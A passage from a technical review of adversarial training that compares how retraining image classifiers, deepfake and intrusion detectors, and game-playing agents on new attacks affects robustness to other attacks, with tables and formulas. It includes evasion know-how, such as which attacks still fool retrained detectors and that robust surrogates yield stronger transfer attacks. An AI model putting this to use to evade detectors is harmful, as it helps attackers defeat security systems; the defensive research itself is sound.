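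An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels and push them well past 0.3, which changes the output. But PGD uses the gradient to choose which pixels to push, and at x = 0 the filter is flat, so the gradient through it is zero even when a larger change would succeed. Attacks that don't use gradients do not have this problem.

Gradient masking persisted when Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on gradient-based ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, and the network learned the same filter. It scored 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but 56.0% under the strongest ℓ2 attack on each image, and its union accuracy was 52.4%. Training had lowered the measured loss partly by preventing the gradient-based search from finding attacks that still worked. An owner who retrains on a gradient-based attack and then tests with similar attacks could also overestimate the model's robustness.

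Training on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone produced genuine robustness that transferred between those two norms. The ℓ1-trained network got 50.6% right under ℓ2 attack, and the ℓ2-trained network got 68.0% right under ℓ1 attack. Under ℓ∞ attack, they got only 0.0% and 0.4% right, respectively. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, ℓ1 training gave substantial ℓ∞ robustness. Whether robustness transfers between two norms therefore depends on the images and the budgets as well as the norms.

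### Large deformations and a loss against every other attack

Kang and colleagues ran a larger grid on full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained a separate network against each of 32 attacks, which covered five types at six or seven budgets each. Three of the types were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The fourth altered the numbers that JPEG compression uses to encode a picture. The fifth, elastic deformation, moved pixels along a smooth field, like stretching a picture printed on rubber. Its budget, ε, limits the pixel displacements before they are smoothed, and ranged from 0.25 to 16 pixels.

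Training on elastic deformations with ε of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against deformations of that size but lowered it against all the other attack types. The comparison seems to be with networks trained on smaller deformations, since Kang and colleagues conclude that greater robustness to large changes of one type can hurt robustness to other types. If so, replacing a network trained on small deformations with one trained on large ones causes negative transfer, but this doesn't show whether the new network would also be weaker than an undefended one.

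Two mechanisms could produce this result. Resisting large deformations may require features that other attacks can easily manipulate, as in Theorem 2. Training on very strong attacks can also make a network worse in general. A network rarely withstands an attack on an image that it misclassifies even without one, so lower clean accuracy tends to reduce accuracy under every attack. Separating the two mechanisms would require comparing networks with equal clean accuracy.

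### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Pictures can become harder to classify without an attacker, for example through camera noise, blur or fog. Researchers measure resistance to such changes with CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to the CIFAR-10 test set at five levels of severity. An undefended network still classifies most of these pictures correctly, so a drop in accuracy after adversarial training is easy to detect.

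There is a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help with noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that, for a linear classifier, the error rate under random noise determines the distance to the nearest misclassified input. If noise with standard deviation σ in each colour value causes errors at rate μ, that distance is

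$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away in ℓ2 distance. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away from the original, more than twenty times as far. Rare errors in heavy noise therefore imply adversarial examples very close to the original, and pushing those away should also reduce errors in noise. Real networks came close to the formula, and adversarial training did raise the level of noise that a CIFAR-10 network could tolerate.

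Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) report in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that, in experiments by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training improved accuracy on noise and many kinds of blur but reduced it on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, accuracy fell from 85.66% to 55.29%. A model used with cameras in fog could therefore lose far more accuracy in ordinary use than the small drop in clean accuracy suggests.

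Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to spatial frequency. High frequencies in a picture are fine details such as edges and grain, and low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark. Noise is more concentrated in high frequencies than natural pictures are, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which helps with corruptions such as noise but hurts with those such as fog.

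To test this, they added noise of the same overall size at different frequencies. With noise at only the lowest frequencies, the undefended network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. At high frequencies, the adversarially trained network did far better. Filtering out high frequencies before classification improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast, much as adversarial training does.

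The frequency account does not predict every result. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, expecting this to improve its accuracy on fog. Its accuracy on the most severe fog instead fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, so matching the fog's frequencies was evidently not enough to prepare the network for the corruption itself.

Changing the perturbation budget used in adversarial training can reverse its average effect on accuracy under common corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, note that several earlier papers had found no benefit, or harm, from adversarial training, but had used publicly available robust networks without adjusting their budgets. Kireev and colleagues trained networks with a range of ℓ∞ budgets and averaged accuracy over all the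 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

| ℓ∞ budget in training | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5% |
| 1/255 | 82.7% |
| 8/255 | 73.8% |

With the usual budget of 8/255, training caused a slight loss. With one eighth of that budget, it produced a gain of eight points and lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%. Kireev and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of clean accuracy, which grows with the budget and eventually outweighs the added robustness. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) similarly reports that accuracy on almost all corruptions declined once ε passed 1 or 2.

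With the best ℓ2 budget, Kireev and colleagues raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures to 83.4%, but accuracy on fog and contrast was still lower than the undefended network's. The gains were also much smaller on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where the best ℓ2 training raised average accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%. The large improvement on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor guide to results on full-size pictures.

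Methods that improve robustness to several attacks can still do badly on corruptions. *Generalist++* includes MSD, which trains on several norms at once. In a small CIFAR-10 network, MSD slightly beat ℓ∞ training under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attack, but it classified only 45.8% of images correctly under the most severe corruptions, against 75.2% for ℓ∞ training. Something may have gone wrong in training or testing, because on a companion set of corrupted images MSD scored 48.0% with the small network and 85.8% with a wider one. If the 45.8% is right, testing only on attacks would have missed a loss of nearly 30 points.

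### Deepfake and intrusion detectors

Detectors need to resist attacks because the people they are meant to catch want to evade them. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors of faked faces on each of three attacks. These were PGD, FGSM (the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues) and FPBA, which alters both pixels and frequencies and was designed to fool deepfake detectors. All three had an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255, so they are different search methods within one attack type.

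The retraining used 80% unaltered pictures and 20% attacked ones, so it was not fully naive. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five detectors. The attack success rate is the percentage of attacked pictures that a detector misclassified, so lower is better.

| Trained on | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures only | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
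| FGSM | 50.6 | 0.4 | 43.4 |
| FPBA | 52.3 | 32.1 | 1.4 |

Every kind of training made every attack less successful, but it had far more effect on the attack used in training. PGD training gave the best protection against the other two attacks. Still, testing the PGD-trained detectors only on PGD would have overstated their robustness, since PGD had a success rate of 0.1% against them while FGSM fooled them on almost a third of pictures. Even the near-zero figures are optimistic, because Serrano and colleagues built the test attacks against the original detectors. An attack adapted to the retrained detectors could succeed much more often.

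They also trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third. This leave-one-out test is closer to what a detector's owner faces than a test on known attacks, since the next attacker may use a method that wasn't included in training. They repeated the test on a second collection of fakes, made with a face-swapping method absent from the training data. The figures are again success rates, in per cent.

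| Attack left out of training | First collection: original detectors | First collection: retrained | Second collection: original detectors | Second collection: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 29.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 29.7 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 64.1 |

On the first collection, retraining clearly helped against the unseen attack, but adding more attacks did not always help. Detectors trained on both PGD and FGSM were slightly more vulnerable to FPBA (35.7%) than those trained on PGD alone (29.5%). The comparison is imperfect because attacked examples stayed at 20% of the data, so detectors trained on both attacks saw half as many examples of each.

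On the second collection, the retrained detectors did worse than the original, undefended ones against every attack left out of training, which is negative transfer. FPBA's success rate rose by almost 19 points. Training on all three test attacks also raised their average success rate there, from 53.0% against the original detectors to 59.1%. The average rose to 58.4% after training on PGD alone and to 66.1% after FGSM alone, but fell to 47.5% after FPBA alone.

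Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfitted to traces of the training attacks. This problem was not visible in ordinary performance. On the unaltered pictures of the second collection, a standard measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real faces rose from 79.8 to between 81.7 and 82.9 with the main training strategies. But unlike the attack success rate, that measure does not depend on where the detector draws the line between real and fake. Some of the increase in attack success could therefore come from a shift in that line rather than from greater sensitivity to the attacks.

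The benefits of adversarial retraining can be uneven even when it covers every test attack. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, altered records of malicious network traffic with eight attacks and retrained fifteen kinds of intrusion detector on all eight together. An attack succeeded if the detector classified the altered record as normal. After retraining, the average success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25, but the abstract gives the starting rate as 0.41, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

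After adversarial training, PGD succeeded only 5% of the time and FGSM 3%. But ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the model, still succeeded 44% of the time, and CW∞, which searches for the smallest effective change, 39%. Against an ensemble of detectors without adversarial training, CW∞ succeeded only 9% of the time, but PGD succeeded 98% of the time. An average across attacks can hide such large differences. These results don't prove that adversarial training made detectors more vulnerable to CW∞, because an ensemble also differs from a single detector in other ways.

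Alatawi got the best results by combining adversarial training with an ensemble, which reduced the attack success rate to zero for seven of the eight attacks and to 27% for ZOO. All eight attacks were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test the defense against unseen attacks. The attacks also altered numerical summaries of traffic, and a real attacker would still need to produce network packets that match the altered summaries.

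### Robust models as a source of attacks

Adversarial training can also affect models other than the one being repaired. Attackers often lack access to their target's weights, but they can build an attack on a surrogate, a model whose weights they do have, and hope that it transfers to the target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether adversarially trained models make better surrogates. They trained 36 image classifiers of different designs with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. They then built attacks on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images.

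| Attack built on | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary surrogate | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates did more damage to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes models rely on recognisable parts of objects, such as an animal's head and legs, while ordinary models depend more on textures and details specific to each model. An attack that disrupts the shared features would then be more likely to work on other models. They compared which pixels most influenced the models' answers, and the results fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

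Adversarial training raised the target's accuracy from 32.9% to 48.1% against an attacker with an ordinary surrogate. Against an attacker with an adversarially trained surrogate, the trained targets did worse than the ordinary ones, by 13.2% to 26.6%. An owner who tests a retrained model only with attacks built on ordinary models could therefore conclude that retraining helped, even though it made the model more vulnerable to attacks built on adversarially trained models.

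This result supports only limited conclusions because the test attacks used ε = 16/255, eight times the training budget, and the models were not trained to withstand changes that large. Most of them also had clean accuracies between 57% and 69%, so they made many errors even without an attack. The finding that robust surrogates produce stronger attacks is more reliable because it holds for each kind of target separately. Publishing the weights of a repaired model may therefore help people attack other models.

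### How the choice of budget can create or hide an effect

The test budget can determine whether the same adversarially trained network looks stronger or weaker than an undefended one. Tramèr and Boneh's undefended and ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 95.7% and 92.0%. If an attacker could rotate pictures only by a negligible amount, both would score close to those figures. The ℓ∞-trained network would then look 3.7 points weaker against rotations, but the difference would be a loss of ordinary performance. At the budget used in the experiment, it was about three points stronger. With a large enough budget, both would fail almost completely and the difference would disappear.

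Kang and colleagues argue that the harm from training on large deformations is visible only over a suitable range of budgets. Even over such a range, the scales of different attacks are not comparable, because doubling the budget ε may strengthen one attack much more than another. They therefore drew only conclusions that do not depend on how the scales line up.

Over a wide range of budgets, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks, but higher accuracy against all the others. This pattern held for every ℓ∞ training budget that helped at all, so it did not depend on how the researchers matched the two scales. An owner who faces an ℓ∞ attack might therefore do better overall by training on ℓ2 attacks, although the model would be slightly less accurate against the ℓ∞ attack.

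Most of these grids compare models trained from random weights, so they do not measure the effect of retraining a model that is already robust. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network that scores 66.2% under ℓ1 attack is retrained on ℓ∞ attacks alone. If it ended up only as robust as a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks from scratch, its accuracy under ℓ1 attack would fall by about 50 points, to 16.4%. But fine-tuning is usually much shorter and starts from weights that already resist ℓ1 attacks, so the actual loss could be far smaller.

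## Experiments that retrain a defended image classifier on each new attack

A few passes of fine-tuning on one attack can remove half or more of a classifier's robustness to another. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models*, took CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted attacks in one norm and fine-tuned them for three passes on attacks in another norm alone. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

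| Original training | Fine-tuned on | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (large network) | ℓ1 | 90.7 → 92.4 | 65.6 → 33.9 | 66.9 → 74.7 | 8.1 → 70.2 |
| ℓ2 (large network) | ℓ∞ | 94.1 → 92.3 | 43.1 → 58.5 | 81.7 → 73.5 | 34.6 → 11.4 |
| ℓ1 (small network) | ℓ∞ | 87.1 → 82.7 | 22.0 → 44.2 | 64.8 → 66.6 | 60.3 → 25.4 |

The ℓ1-trained network lost 35 points of accuracy under ℓ1 attack after three passes of retraining. A network of the same design, trained from random weights on ℓ∞ attacks only, scored 6.3% under ℓ1 attack, so the three passes caused about two thirds of the loss that would have come from replacing the original network with that one. In the first row, clean accuracy rose while accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell by almost half, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss.

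### One network through four attacks

Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on a longer series of attacks. They first trained it on ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, then fine-tuned it on StAdv, which distorts shapes by moving pixels slightly, then on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, and finally on ReColor, which shifts a picture's colours. In the version below, each round used only the newest attack (naive retraining). Figures are accuracy in per cent.

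| Latest training attack | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (initial training) | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| StAdv | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 5.87 |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.74 |
| Recolouring | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

Fine-tuning on StAdv raised accuracy under that attack by 52 points, but lowered accuracy by 24 points under ℓ2 attack, 22 under ℓ∞ attack and 10 on unmodified images. The ℓ2 drop is forgetting, because the network had previously trained on ℓ2 attacks. It had never trained on ℓ∞ attacks, so the drop there is negative transfer.

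The next round, which trained on ℓ∞ attacks, had large benefits beyond its target. It brought ℓ2 accuracy back to slightly above its original level and improved clean accuracy and accuracy under recolouring. But accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.50% to 11.17%, and then to 3.93% after training on recolouring attacks.

After three repairs, the network was within about three points of its starting value on every measure except recolouring. It had lost almost all the robustness it gained from the StAdv repair. An attacker who could choose among the four attacks would still succeed on more than 97% of images.

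The size of the losses depended on the order of the attacks. When Dai and colleagues trained first against ℓ∞, then StAdv, recolouring and ℓ2, the StAdv round cut ℓ∞ accuracy from 51.44% to 31.14%. The recolouring round then cut StAdv accuracy from 55.88% to 12.77%. The final ℓ2 round brought ℓ∞ accuracy back up to 44.93%, and union accuracy ended at 15.78%.

### Replaying earlier attacks

The simplest remedy is to keep using every attack the owner knows about during retraining. Worst-case replay applies Tramèr and Boneh's joint training to fine-tuning. For each image, it trains the network on the known attack that raises the loss most.

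After the StAdv round, worst-case replay beat naive fine-tuning on every measure in the table. Its accuracy was 57.07% under ℓ2 attack, compared with 45.45% for naive fine-tuning, and 58.67% versus 54.50% under StAdv itself. The extra ℓ2 accuracy lost by naive fine-tuning was therefore not necessary to resist StAdv. After all four attacks, replay had a union accuracy of 36.02%, compared with 2.49% for naive fine-tuning.

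Even with replay, ℓ2 accuracy fell by almost 13 points in the StAdv round. A network trained from random weights on the worst of ℓ2 and StAdv attacks reached a similar ℓ2 accuracy of 58.65%. So about half of the 24-point drop without replay came from leaving out the old attack, and the rest came with adding StAdv to the training at all.

Replay also offered little protection against attacks outside the replayed set. In the StAdv round, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, which the owner did not yet know about, fell from 28.41% to 12.51% despite replay. An owner who tests only against known attacks would miss this drop.

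Worst-case replay becomes slower as the list of attacks grows, because every image needs every attack. Croce and Hein avoid this by using one attack per batch and choosing it according to how badly the network is doing:

$$P(\text{attack } i) = \frac{\text{err}_i}{\sum_j \text{err}_j}$$

Here errᵢ is a running average of the network's error rate under attack i. If the error rates are 30% under ℓ2 attack and 60% under StAdv, the trainer uses StAdv for about two thirds of the batches. The averages come from batches already used in training, so they require no extra attacks.

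Croce and Hein's method trains on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks but not ℓ2 attacks, because resistance to the first two should also protect against the third. A linear classifier that resists two changes to an image also resists any weighted average of them. The averages of ℓ1 changes up to 12 and ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 include every ℓ2 change up to about 0.62, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, but the prediction held well in Croce and Hein's tests.

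On a small ℓ∞-trained network, three passes of this method raised union accuracy over the three norms from 7.7% to 42.2% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 48.1% to 44.3%. Worst-case replay reached the same union accuracy but took 466 seconds per pass instead of 160. Training from random weights for 80 passes did little better, reaching 42.4% with the same sampling and 44.0% with worst-case training.

Most of the benefit came from including the old attack at all, and the error-rate weighting seems to matter little. The weighting improved union accuracy by at most 0.7 points, depending on the starting network, compared with choosing ℓ1 or ℓ∞ at random with equal probability.

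Sampling was less effective on Dai and colleagues' more varied attacks. Its final union accuracy was 29.44%, compared with 36.02% for worst-case replay, mainly because its accuracy under StAdv was 13 points lower.

### Penalising changes in the logits

Replay acts on the choice of training images. Dai and colleagues also change the loss, with a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's logits, which are the scores it gives each class before converting them to probabilities. The motivation is a bound on the difference between the losses under two attacks, L₁ and L₂, where L₁ is the larger:

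$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

Here r₁(x) and r₂(x) are the largest Euclidean distances that each attack can move the logits of image x from their clean values. M₁ is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change as the logits move. D accounts for the error from using a sample of n images, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Each attack moves the logits some distance from their clean values, so the logits under the two attacks can be no further apart than the sum of those distances. The losses can then differ by at most M₁ times that sum, apart from D. For example, if the attacks move the logits by 2 and 3 on average and M₁ is 1, the losses differ by at most 5, apart from D. The same sum limits the gap between the clean loss and the loss under the worse of the two attacks.

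To reduce these distances, the trainer does the following for each batch:

1. Search within the attack's budget for the change that moves the logits furthest from their clean values, using a single step to save time.
2. Measure that distance and average it over the batch.
3. Multiply the average by a constant λ and add it to the usual training loss.

The bound is a weak guarantee against forgetting because it compares two attacks on the same network, not the network before and after fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover the change from fine-tuning. A small gap can also mean that the network does badly everywhere, since a network that gave every image the same logits would have no gap. The case for the penalty therefore depends on the experiments.

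In those experiments, the largest effect came before any fine-tuning. Setting λ = 1 in the initial ℓ2 training raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23%, although the network had never trained on StAdv, and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. A separate run with λ = 0.5 reached only 17.44% under StAdv, so the gain was sensitive to λ. The StAdv figures may be too high because they come from a 20-step gradient attack, while the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures come from the stronger AutoAttack suite.

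When the penalised network then trained on StAdv alone, its ℓ2 accuracy fell by 7.6 points rather than 24.3. The protection faded over later rounds, as accuracy under StAdv fell from 61.50% to 47.33% and then to 25.77%. The final union accuracy was 19.20%. Combining the penalty with error-rate sampling raised final accuracy under StAdv to 58.50% and union accuracy to 34.92%.

Dai and colleagues also tried the penalty during fine-tuning on 144 pairs of old and new attacks, using ImageNette, a ten-class set of full-size photographs. It usually raised union accuracy over the two attacks, by as much as 8.66 points, with some loss of clean accuracy. Its effect on accuracy against the old attack alone was mixed, and generally negative when the new attack was ℓ∞. A version that takes less compute, because it uses random noise instead of searching for a perturbation, helped in initial training but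 generally did harm in fine-tuning.

### Training hours and starting again from scratch

An owner could instead discard the old network and train a new one on all known attacks. The table compares the options after all four attacks on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuning hours include the initial training and all three updates.

| Method | Clean | Average over attacks | Union | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
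| Fine-tuning: newest attack only | 90.41 | 42.26 | 2.49 | 16.14 |
| Fine-tuning: worst-case replay | 83.64 | 57.71 | 36.02 | 26.75 |
| Fine-tuning: error-rate sampling | 86.64 | 54.41 | 29.44 | 15.69 |
| Fine-tuning: error-rate sampling and penalty | 87.62 | 58.85 | 34.92 | 26.86 |
| From scratch: worst attack per image | 84.30 | 54.18 | 37.44 | 61.09 |
| From scratch: randomly chosen attack per batch | 86.32 | 54.27 | 30.76 | 13.15 |

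Regularised fine-tuning (sampling plus the penalty) took less than half as long as worst-case training from scratch and came within three points of its union accuracy. It had the highest average accuracy of any method here. Its total time was almost the same as worst-case replay's, because the penalty nearly doubled the initial training time. But its update for the fourth attack took 3.35 hours, compared with 8.45 for worst-case replay, which may matter more than the total to an owner with a vulnerable model in service.

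Training from scratch with random sampling takes 13.15 hours if the owner knows all four attacks at the outset. If the attacks arrive one at a time, the owner has to start again each time, which Dai and colleagues estimate takes about 44 hours in total, compared with about 17 for fine-tuning. In their conference talk, they put the saving from the regularised method at more than a factor of three per update.

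These timings are approximate. An appendix gives 55.54 hours for worst-case training from scratch, and 11.15 hours rather than 17.17 for the penalised initial training. The times for training from scratch also include only the passes up to the best-performing one, while those for fine-tuning include all ten, which makes fine-tuning look slightly slower than it would if both were counted the same way.

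### Other images and other orders

Regularised fine-tuning had a much less consistent advantage outside the main CIFAR-10 experiment. The next table gives final union accuracy (%) over the same four attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNette and CIFAR-100. "ℓ2 first" is the order already described, and "ℓ∞ first" is the order that ends with ℓ2.

| Images and order | Newest attack only | Worst-case replay | Error-rate sampling | Sampling and penalty | Worst-case from scratch |
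|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 first | 2.5 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ first | 15.8 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 first | 22.6 | 41.4 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ first | 50.3 | 54.2 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 first | 1.4 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ first | 9.9 | 18.6 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Worst-case training from scratch and worst-case replay without the penalty each beat regularised fine-tuning in five of the six cases. Training from scratch led by nearly 13 points on ImageNette when ℓ2 was the first attack. On CIFAR-100, also with ℓ2 first, adding the penalty to sampling lowered union accuracy. Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks is very hard on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy is only 60% to 70%. They say that their method does not beat existing approaches in every setting.

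Naive retraining was much less harmful on ImageNette when the network began with ℓ∞ training. Union accuracy over all four attacks was 50.32% at the start and 50.29% after three rounds of fine-tuning on one attack at a time, with no severe forgetting.

Every fine-tuning method did better with ℓ∞ first than with ℓ2 first. This doesn't prove that ℓ∞ is the better starting point, because the two orders also end with different attacks, and naive fine-tuning in particular favours the last attack.

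### Parameter drift and newer remedies

Wang and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust network. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most attacks that alter a picture's appearance, such as blur or fog, but training on most of those attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness. Summed over the grid of training and test attacks, the changes in accuracy came to −0.355, or about −36 percentage points. The average change per cell is small, but the sum includes the gains on the attacks used in training, so the net loss across the rest of the grid was larger than those gains.

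They attribute the losses to parameter drift, meaning that fine-tuning moves the weights too far from values that resisted the earlier attacks. For two attacks, they derive a distance within which the average loss should not rise:

$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Δθ is the change in the weights, and ∇R_avg is the gradient of the average loss under the two attacks. ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the new attack alone, and λ_max measures how sharply the average loss curves. If the gradient has length 1, cos ψ is 0.5 and λ_max is 10, the weights can safely move at most 0.1. When the attacks conflict more, cos ψ shrinks and so does this limit. The formula is a local approximation and applies only to the average loss, so the old attack can still become more effective while the new one becomes less effective.

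Wang and colleagues try to limit drift by switching attacks often and favouring those whose recent use lowered the loss under several attacks. They report better overall robustness than with random sampling or Croce and Hein's method.

Another approach ties the network's behaviour under the new attack to its behaviour under the old one. Jiang and Singh (2024) found in *RAMP* that a single pass of ℓ1 fine-tuning sharply reduced a network's ℓ∞ robustness, and that Croce and Hein's sampling also reduced it considerably. For images that the network classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attack, their method pushes its predictions under ℓ1 attack towards its predictions under ℓ∞ attack. After one pass, union accuracy on the training images was 14% higher than with Croce and Hein's method and 28% higher than with ℓ1 fine-tuning alone. Their best fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network reached 53.3% union accuracy on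 the three norms, compared with 51.2% for Croce and Hein's best.

Replay is harder if the owner has lost the old attack data or cannot generate the attack again. In place of that data, *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) uses noisy, cropped and rotated versions of the new attack's images, and trains the new network to give the same outputs on them as the old network did. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where only a few examples of each new attack are available, as might happen just after an incident. It replays artificial features that imitate those of earlier attacks.

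Other designs give attacks separate parts of the network, so that retraining on a new attack overwrites less of what the model learned from earlier ones. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) leave a large pretrained model unchanged and add small trainable modules, with a new router for each attack that decides which modules to use. After training on seven attacks in sequence on ImageNet, their model classified 61% to 64% of images correctly under each attack, compared with 55% to 58% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Those figures cover a fixed list of attacks. A more demanding test would include an attacker who knows the design and could also try to steer an image to the wrong router.

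*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) also routes images among specialised modules, to resist attacks in all three norms. It raised union accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 18.23%, from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. The network therefore still misclassifies more than four fifths of images when the attacker can choose the norm.

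## Experiments with game-playing agents retrained against one opponent

An attacker can rarely edit a game-playing agent's observations the way an image attacker edits pixels, but may be able to control the agent's opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries that beat simulated robots mainly by confusing them, then retrained one robot against its adversary. The retrained robot resisted that adversary but played worse against a normal opponent, and new adversaries beat it at least as often as the first had beaten the original robot.

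### Opponents that win without playing well

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using rewards. Gleave and colleagues searched for an adversary.

1. Freeze the victim's policy.
2. Let a new opponent with random weights play against it.
3. Reward the opponent for each win and penalise it for each loss or tie.
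4. Keep updating the opponent's policy for 20 million timesteps, or single moments of play.

When the victim's weights are frozen, it behaves like part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. The attacker has to play against the victim but doesn't need access to its weights. Freezing is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

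The victims were simulated robots that OpenAI had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. Each adversary trained for less than 3% as many timesteps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, the victim is a runner who wins by crossing a finish line, and the opponent is a blocker who wins by preventing this. The normal blocker won 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

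To check that the adversary was winning by confusing the runner, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The adversary was almost harmless to a runner that could not see it. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's success. Seeing the opponent improved the runner's results against the normal blocker by 31 points, but it also gave the adversary a way to attack. Similarly, the theoretical examples have features that help in ordinary use but are easy to manipulate. The players also have no simple ranking from best to worst, much like the moves in rock-paper-scissors.

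Adversaries were less effective in some other games. In a wrestling game between humanoid robots, the adversary loses immediately if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did.

### Repairing the runner

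Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in You Shall Not Pass in two ways. One version played only the adversary (naive retraining). The other played either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game, which is a form of replay. The mixed retraining lasted 20 million timesteps, the same as the adversary's own training (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*).

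Both versions cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. The naively retrained runner, however, forgot how to play against the normal blocker, a failure that Gleave and colleagues describe as catastrophic. Mixed retraining limited the damage, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. (The paper's figures for the original runner vary by a point from place to place.)

The mixed version played against the adversary in only half of its games and resisted it about as well as the naive version did, so resisting the adversary did not require the severe forgetting. Dai and colleagues found something similar with images, where replaying earlier attacks protected robustness to them without weakening resistance to the new attack.

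The retrained runner won 43% of its games against the normal blocker, down from 52% before retraining, a remaining loss that Gleave calls small. Each percentage comes from 1,000 games, so chance in the games would normally produce a difference of only about two points. The loss is almost certainly real for this pair of runners, though another retraining run might produce a larger or smaller one.

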